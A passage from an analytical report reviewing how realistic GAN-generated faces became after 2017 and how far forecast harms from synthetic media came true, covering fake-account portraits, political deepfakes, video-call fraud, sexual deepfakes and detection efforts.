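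Zhou and colleagues did not test Progressive GAN at 1024 × 1024. The nearest evidence comes from StyleGAN. People could not tell its faces from real ones at 64 × 64, but at full size they caught more than 70 percent of its truncated faces. Progressive GAN did worse than StyleGAN in the small-image test and had a worse FID on FFHQ, so it probably would have done no better at full size, although FFHQ is more varied than CelebA-HQ and may be harder to imitate. The claim by Brundage and colleagues was therefore probably wrong for a random full-size face and an attentive viewer. It was closer to the truth for a hand-picked face, a small picture, or a viewer with no reason to be suspicious.

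Researchers who built these systems were more cautious at the time. In the paper behind the fourth panel, Karras and colleagues wrote that "there is a long way to true photorealism". They mentioned faults in fine detail and straight objects that came out curved, but thought that convincing realism "may now be within reach", especially for CelebA-HQ faces. Alec Radford, lead author of the DCGAN paper and by then a researcher at OpenAI, was quoted in Scientific American's *Spot the Fake* on 1 April 2018, less than two months after the report. He said GAN images could be "realistic-looking at a glance" but were still far from true photorealism, and that high-quality video was even further away.

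The FID scores in the table's last column can be a poor guide to how convincing the faces look to people. Truncation made StyleGAN's full-size faces more convincing but worsened their FID from 4.4 to 13.8, because FID also penalises loss of variety. Across the six systems, Zhou and colleagues found essentially no correlation between FID and human judgement (−0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement). Six systems is a small sample, but the problem is easy to understand, because a forger who needs one convincing portrait does not need a generator that can produce every kind of face.

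### After StyleGAN

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced StyleGAN2 a year after the original. *Feature Quantization Improves GAN Training* (2020) reports an FID of 3.31 for StyleGAN2 on full-size FFHQ faces, and 3.19 for a modified version. The best scores on these photographs had fallen from about 8 with Progressive GAN to a little over 3.

By then full-size faces could deceive attentive viewers as well. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier experiments as showing that people cannot tell StyleGAN2 faces from photographs and often find the synthetic faces more realistic. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* also describes people as highly error-prone at this task, and cites research in which they judged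 synthetic faces more trustworthy than real ones.

Psychologists call the tendency to rate synthetic faces as more real than photographs of real people "AI hyperrealism". One explanation is that generated faces look more average and familiar than real ones and are less memorable, which people take as a sign that they are real. The truncation result fits this explanation, since faces generated from inputs near the average fooled more people. The 2019 test also showed a faint sign of hyperrealism at 64 × 64 pixels, where judges accepted 62.2 percent of StyleGAN's faces as real and 60.7 percent of the photographs.

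Diffusion models have since displaced GANs in most uses, and FID has become a less reliable record of progress. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran what was then the largest human study of image generators and found that none of 17 automatic measures correlated strongly with human judgement. People rated diffusion models as more realistic than their FIDs suggested. Stein and colleagues traced part of the problem to the network that extracts the image features, and found that a newer one, DINOv2, allowed a much richer evaluation.

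FID is particularly unreliable for faces. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of diffusion models, notes that FID underrates these models on FFHQ compared with human perception. FID uses features that Inception learned from ImageNet, whose categories fit portraits poorly. The score partly reflects how well the generated images match the mix of ImageNet categories the network finds in the real ones, which may have little to do with whether a face is convincing. FID is still the most popular measure, but a graph of it carried forward from 2017 would probably understate how much more realistic faces have become.

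### Images of people the viewer knows

All these tests used strangers' faces, but Kramer and colleagues found in 2025 that AI-generated images of familiar faces were also indistinguishable from real photographs. Fakes of familiar people ought to be easier to catch because viewers know what the face should look like, whereas with a stranger they can only look for signs that the picture is artificial.

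The 2018 forecasts were mostly about real people, so this result bears on them more directly than any test of invented faces does. By 2025, image generators could depict a chosen person well enough to fool viewers who knew the face, at least in still pictures.

Software does not yet make up for the weakness of human judgement. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, a recent study of human detection, describes current automatic tools as not accurate enough to separate real from fake content. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* tested whether people have a single ability to detect synthetic content, and found that people who are better at detecting fake faces are not generally better at detecting fake voices.

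## Did the misuse the report foresaw take place, and did this technology cause it?

Most of the misuse that Brundage and colleagues foresaw has taken place, some of it within the five years they considered. The systems in the figure caused only a small part of it. People used GANs to make portraits for fake social media accounts, but the face-swapped videos of 2017 came from a different kind of neural network.

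### How the first face swaps worked

The Reddit user "deepfakes", whose name became the general word, published the network behind the early videos. According to *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey of the methods, it was a pair of autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. To put person A's face on person B's body, the program works as follows:

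- It trains one encoder on pictures of both people, but gives each person a separate decoder. It alternates between the two until both decoders rebuild their faces well.
- The shared encoder learns to record what any face can have, such as an expression or a direction. Each decoder learns what one person looks like.
- For each frame of the film, the program passes B's face through the encoder and then through A's decoder. The result is A's face with B's expression.

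If E is the encoder and D_A is A's decoder, the swapped frame is D_A(E(x_B)). Users have to train the network again for each new pair of people, as *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) points out. This basic design has no discriminator and is trained only to reproduce real photographs accurately.

*Swapped Face Detection using Deep Learning and Subjective Assessment* (2019) describes a GAN variant of the face-swapping method, which treats the autoencoder as a generator and adds a discriminator. Most of the face-swapped videos in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), a collection for testing detection software, still came from the autoencoder, and some of the others came from GAN-based methods. One of these methods was a modified StyleGAN, the successor to the system behind the 2017 portrait. A later method, MegaFS, also used StyleGAN to swap faces at higher resolution,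 according to *DFGC 2022* (2022). But free tools such as DeepFaceLab still relied on the autoencoder design in 2023, as *FakeTracer* (2023) notes. The deepfakes of 2017 would probably have appeared without any of the four systems in the figure.

### Invented faces on fake accounts

The misuse that most closely matches the figure began with StyleGAN. In February 2019, two months after the StyleGAN paper, a website called thispersondoesnotexist.com began showing visitors a new synthetic face each time they refreshed the page. Anyone could then save a synthetic portrait without training or installing a network.

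Ten months later Facebook removed a network of 610 Facebook accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, wrote that the network promoted The BL, a US-based media company, and that some accounts used AI-made profile photos to pose as Americans. Facebook linked the network to Epoch Media Group, another US media organisation, and to people in Vietnam working for it. About 55 million accounts, most of them outside the United States, followed the network's pages, and the network had spent nearly $9.5 million on advertising.

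Those totals cover the whole network, and synthetic faces were a small part of it. Outside investigators from Graphika, a company that studies influence campaigns, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined some of the accounts before the removal. DFRLab (2019) reported that "dozens" had AI-generated portraits, the first large-scale use of such portraits the investigators knew of. Other fake accounts used photographs copied from elsewhere online, sometimes of the wrong sex for the persona.

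The practice spread quickly. In September 2020 Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages that it attributed to people associated with Russia's Internet Research Agency, and Graphika found that the accounts' invented personas had AI-generated portraits. By 2022, more than two-thirds of the deceptive networks removed by Meta, Facebook's parent company, included accounts with probable GAN portraits (Nimmo and Agranovich, *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, 2022). Nimmo, who led Meta's threat intelligence, suggested in OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022) that operators saw the faces as "a better and better way to hide". Investigators can often trace a stolen photograph with a reverse image search, but this does not work for an invented face because there is no original to find.

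Nimmo and Agranovich add that the faces did not help anyone evade Meta, because the company looks for suspicious behaviour rather than suspicious pictures. That is plausible but hard to confirm from Meta's figures, which include only the networks it caught.

Two studies of Twitter measured how common the faces were among ordinary accounts. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, exploited a side effect of how these systems learn. StyleGAN's training photographs are all aligned in the same way, so its portraits have their eyes in almost exactly the same place. For every profile picture containing one face, the researchers calculated

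$$G = \frac{\lVert L - L_{\text{GAN}} \rVert + \lVert R - R_{\text{GAN}} \rVert}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

L and R are the positions of the left and right eyes, as fractions of the picture's width and height, and the other two terms are the average positions in 10,000 known GAN portraits. A score of 0 is an exact match, and 1 is the maximum. A cutoff of 0.02 identified 99.4 percent of the portraits from 1,420 known fake accounts.

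Yang and colleagues then applied it to 254,275 accounts that had posted on 1 June 2023, drawn from a random 1 percent of tweets. The cutoff flagged 1,181 of them, and two of the researchers inspected each one. They agreed that 54 were very likely GAN portraits and that 113 were at least likely ones, or 0.021 to 0.044 percent of the sample. On a day with 40.2 million active users, that would be about 8,500 to 17,900 accounts.

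Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, trained a neural network to detect generated faces. Existing detectors had failed because Twitter compresses and resizes pictures, so the team uploaded 10,000 faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com and 10,000 real photographs to Twitter and trained the network on the downloaded copies. Among 14,989,385 profile pictures collected in March 2023, the network flagged 7,723 as fake, or 0.052 percent. The team estimated that about 1.4 percent of the flagged pictures were real photographs, and that the network had missed about 3 percent of the fakes it was built to find. Both studies would miss many faces from other kinds of generator, so the true share was probably higher.

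The figure of one account in 2,000 is compatible with the figure of two-thirds of Meta's networks, because a network counts even if only a few of its accounts have a synthetic face. Many of the accounts were spam. Of the 1,420 fake accounts that Yang and colleagues collected, 246 replied to strangers with forged screenshots of Elon Musk's posts that led to scam websites. Another 1,066 reposted messages from a shared list that included Musk, Fox News and a distributor of Japanese cartoons. These accounts averaged about ten followers, and the researchers could not determine why they reposted the messages. Ricker and colleagues found clusters advertising cryptocurrency, giveaways and pornography, and some accounts arguing about Ukraine, vaccines and elections.

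Here a successor to the technology in the figure contributed directly. But spammers were already using stolen photographs, and synthetic ones mainly saved them effort and made their accounts harder to trace. Neither study shows that the faces made anyone more likely to believe a message.

### Fake leaders, false denials and fraud

By 2020, artists and pranksters had made many deepfakes of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin. The clearest hostile example within the five-year limit came in March 2022, when hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, and Zelensky denied it the same day. The forecast of fake videos of leaders therefore came true in time, although the authors had expected the videos to be highly realistic. In February 2023, as the five years ended, Graphika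 reported that pro-Chinese actors were promoting AI-generated video of fictitious people, a moving version of what the figure shows.

Synthetic media affected elections less than many people had feared. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy*, judged that it had very little impact on the 2020 US election. Perhaps the only notable case was an invented persona with a GAN portrait, used in a disinformation campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter. According to the law firm Steptoe, intelligence officials told journalists that China and Iran had prepared deepfakes for that election but never released them. As late as July 2022, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded in a report covered by Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022) that "the potential for havoc is yet to be realized".

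More prominent cases followed after the five years ended. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an advertisement with AI-generated pictures of imagined disasters after Joe Biden's re-election. The pictures were labelled as AI-generated, so the advertisement was closer to illustration than to forgery. In January 2024 a US political consultant arranged automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and urged thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The calls were audio rather than video, but they match the forecast much better because they made a real leader seem to say something he had never said.

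The prediction that people would dismiss genuine evidence as fake came true within a year. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup a week after the government released a video of the president, who had been ill abroad. Critics had called the video a deepfake, but later forensic tests found no sign of manipulation. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. People can falsely call evidence fake without using any software, as long as their audience has heard of deepfakes, so publicity about the technology may have contributed more to these cases than the technology itself.

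Fraud took longer to reach the form that Brundage and colleagues described. In 2019 a British energy company lost $243,000 to a caller who imitated an executive's voice, although the evidence that the caller used AI comes from the company's insurer. In June 2022 the FBI warned of complaints about deepfakes in remote job interviews. The best-known case of impersonation on a video call came in early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup joined a call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fake, and the employee transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to the fraudsters. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance. The 2018 scenario was more ambitious, with a chatbot that holds a long conversation and then appears on camera as someone else.

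### Sexual images

The most common harm was face-swapped pornography, which hurts the women in it whether or not viewers believe it is real. Brundage and colleagues barely considered this harm. They discussed the face-swapped videos on Reddit mainly as a threat to trust in video, and did not include sexual abuse among their scenarios.

In April 2018, the same month Clark told Congress there was no indication of direct harm, strangers circulated a deepfake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. According to Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a post by critics of the sceptical view, people then threatened Ayyub with rape and death and published her home address, and she stopped writing for months.

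The most widely quoted estimate comes from Deeptrace, a company that sold detection services. It counted about 15,000 deepfake videos online, of which 96 percent were sexual, and 99 percent of those put women's faces into pornography without their consent. These percentages are less certain than they look, because such a search finds dedicated pornography sites more easily than private messages or one-off frauds. Demand for sexual deepfakes is not in doubt, since MrDeepFakes, a site founded after Reddit's ban, had about 12 million monthly users by November 2023 and did not close until May 2025.

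Mainstream products have since made such images easier to produce, because users no longer need to collect hundreds of pictures or train a pair of decoders. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to digitally undress women in ordinary photographs.

### The sceptical case

Tim Hwang, formerly Google's global policy lead on AI, was among those who thought the danger was exaggerated. In a July 2020 assessment for CSET, Hwang asked how fast the technology was advancing, who would adopt it, and why a propagandist would choose a deepfake over a cruder fake that might work just as well. Hwang expected simple deepfakes to become easy to make but thought detection could keep them "largely at bay". The greater threat, Hwang thought, would come from custom fakes made by skilled, well-funded groups, but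 even these groups would need time to train a model and enough footage of the target, and would have to avoid leaving clues to their identity.

Hwang (2020) explains the reasoning in more detail in *Deepfakes*, which a NATO-accredited centre published two months earlier. Propagandists already had "cheapfakes", such as slowed-down videos that made the US politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, or a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman captioned as a congresswoman who was born in 1982. Popular deepfake tools would also be easier to counter, because every fake they produced could help train a detector.

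The argument about cheapfakes held up well for several years. It explains why few deepfakes appeared in the 2020 election better than a shortage of technology does, especially if China and Iran had deepfakes ready and chose not to use them. The argument about detectors also has some support, since Ricker and colleagues could find faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com with few errors because so many people took their portraits from that site.

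Hwang's estimate of the cost was weaker. The example of state-of-the-art deepfake production, with eight processors at several thousand dollars each, came from the Progressive GAN paper, which covered training a network to invent large faces. Hobbyists were swapping real faces on home computers. Good swaps still took effort. The maker of a popular series of fake Tom Cruise videos in 2021 trained a model for two months on two graphics cards that cost more than $5,000 each. But the requirements fell quickly. Newer methods can swap faces they were not trained on, and *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes considerable falls in the data, computing power and money needed for a realistic fake. The Center for Internet Security's *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes capable tools as widely accessible since 2020.

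Hwang was least accurate about who would do the damage. The cheap, simple fakes that were supposed to be manageable have hurt the largest number of identifiable people, nearly all of them women. The Arup fraudsters were after money rather than political influence. Detection does little for someone in Ayyub's position, because labeling a video as fake does not stop people from sharing it. Hwang did anticipate one later development, warning that attention to deepfakes could distract from conversational programs that write for false identities. Yang and colleagues found 67 fake accounts that combined GAN portraits with replies written by ChatGPT.

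Brundage and colleagues hoped software would detect forgeries and certificates would prove recordings authentic, but neither hope has been fulfilled so far. Facebook and its partners launched a public detection contest in 2019, and the winning program classified only about 65 percent of unfamiliar videos correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Detectors still tend to fail on generators they were not trained on, and Yang and colleagues warn that methods for catching GAN faces don't work on images from diffusion models. Authentication has made more progress. Since 2021 a group of technology and media companies has developed C2PA, a standard that attaches a signed record of a file's origin, and some cameras and phones now support it. But the record is voluntary and easily lost when someone uploads or copies the file, so a missing record doesn't show that a file is fake.
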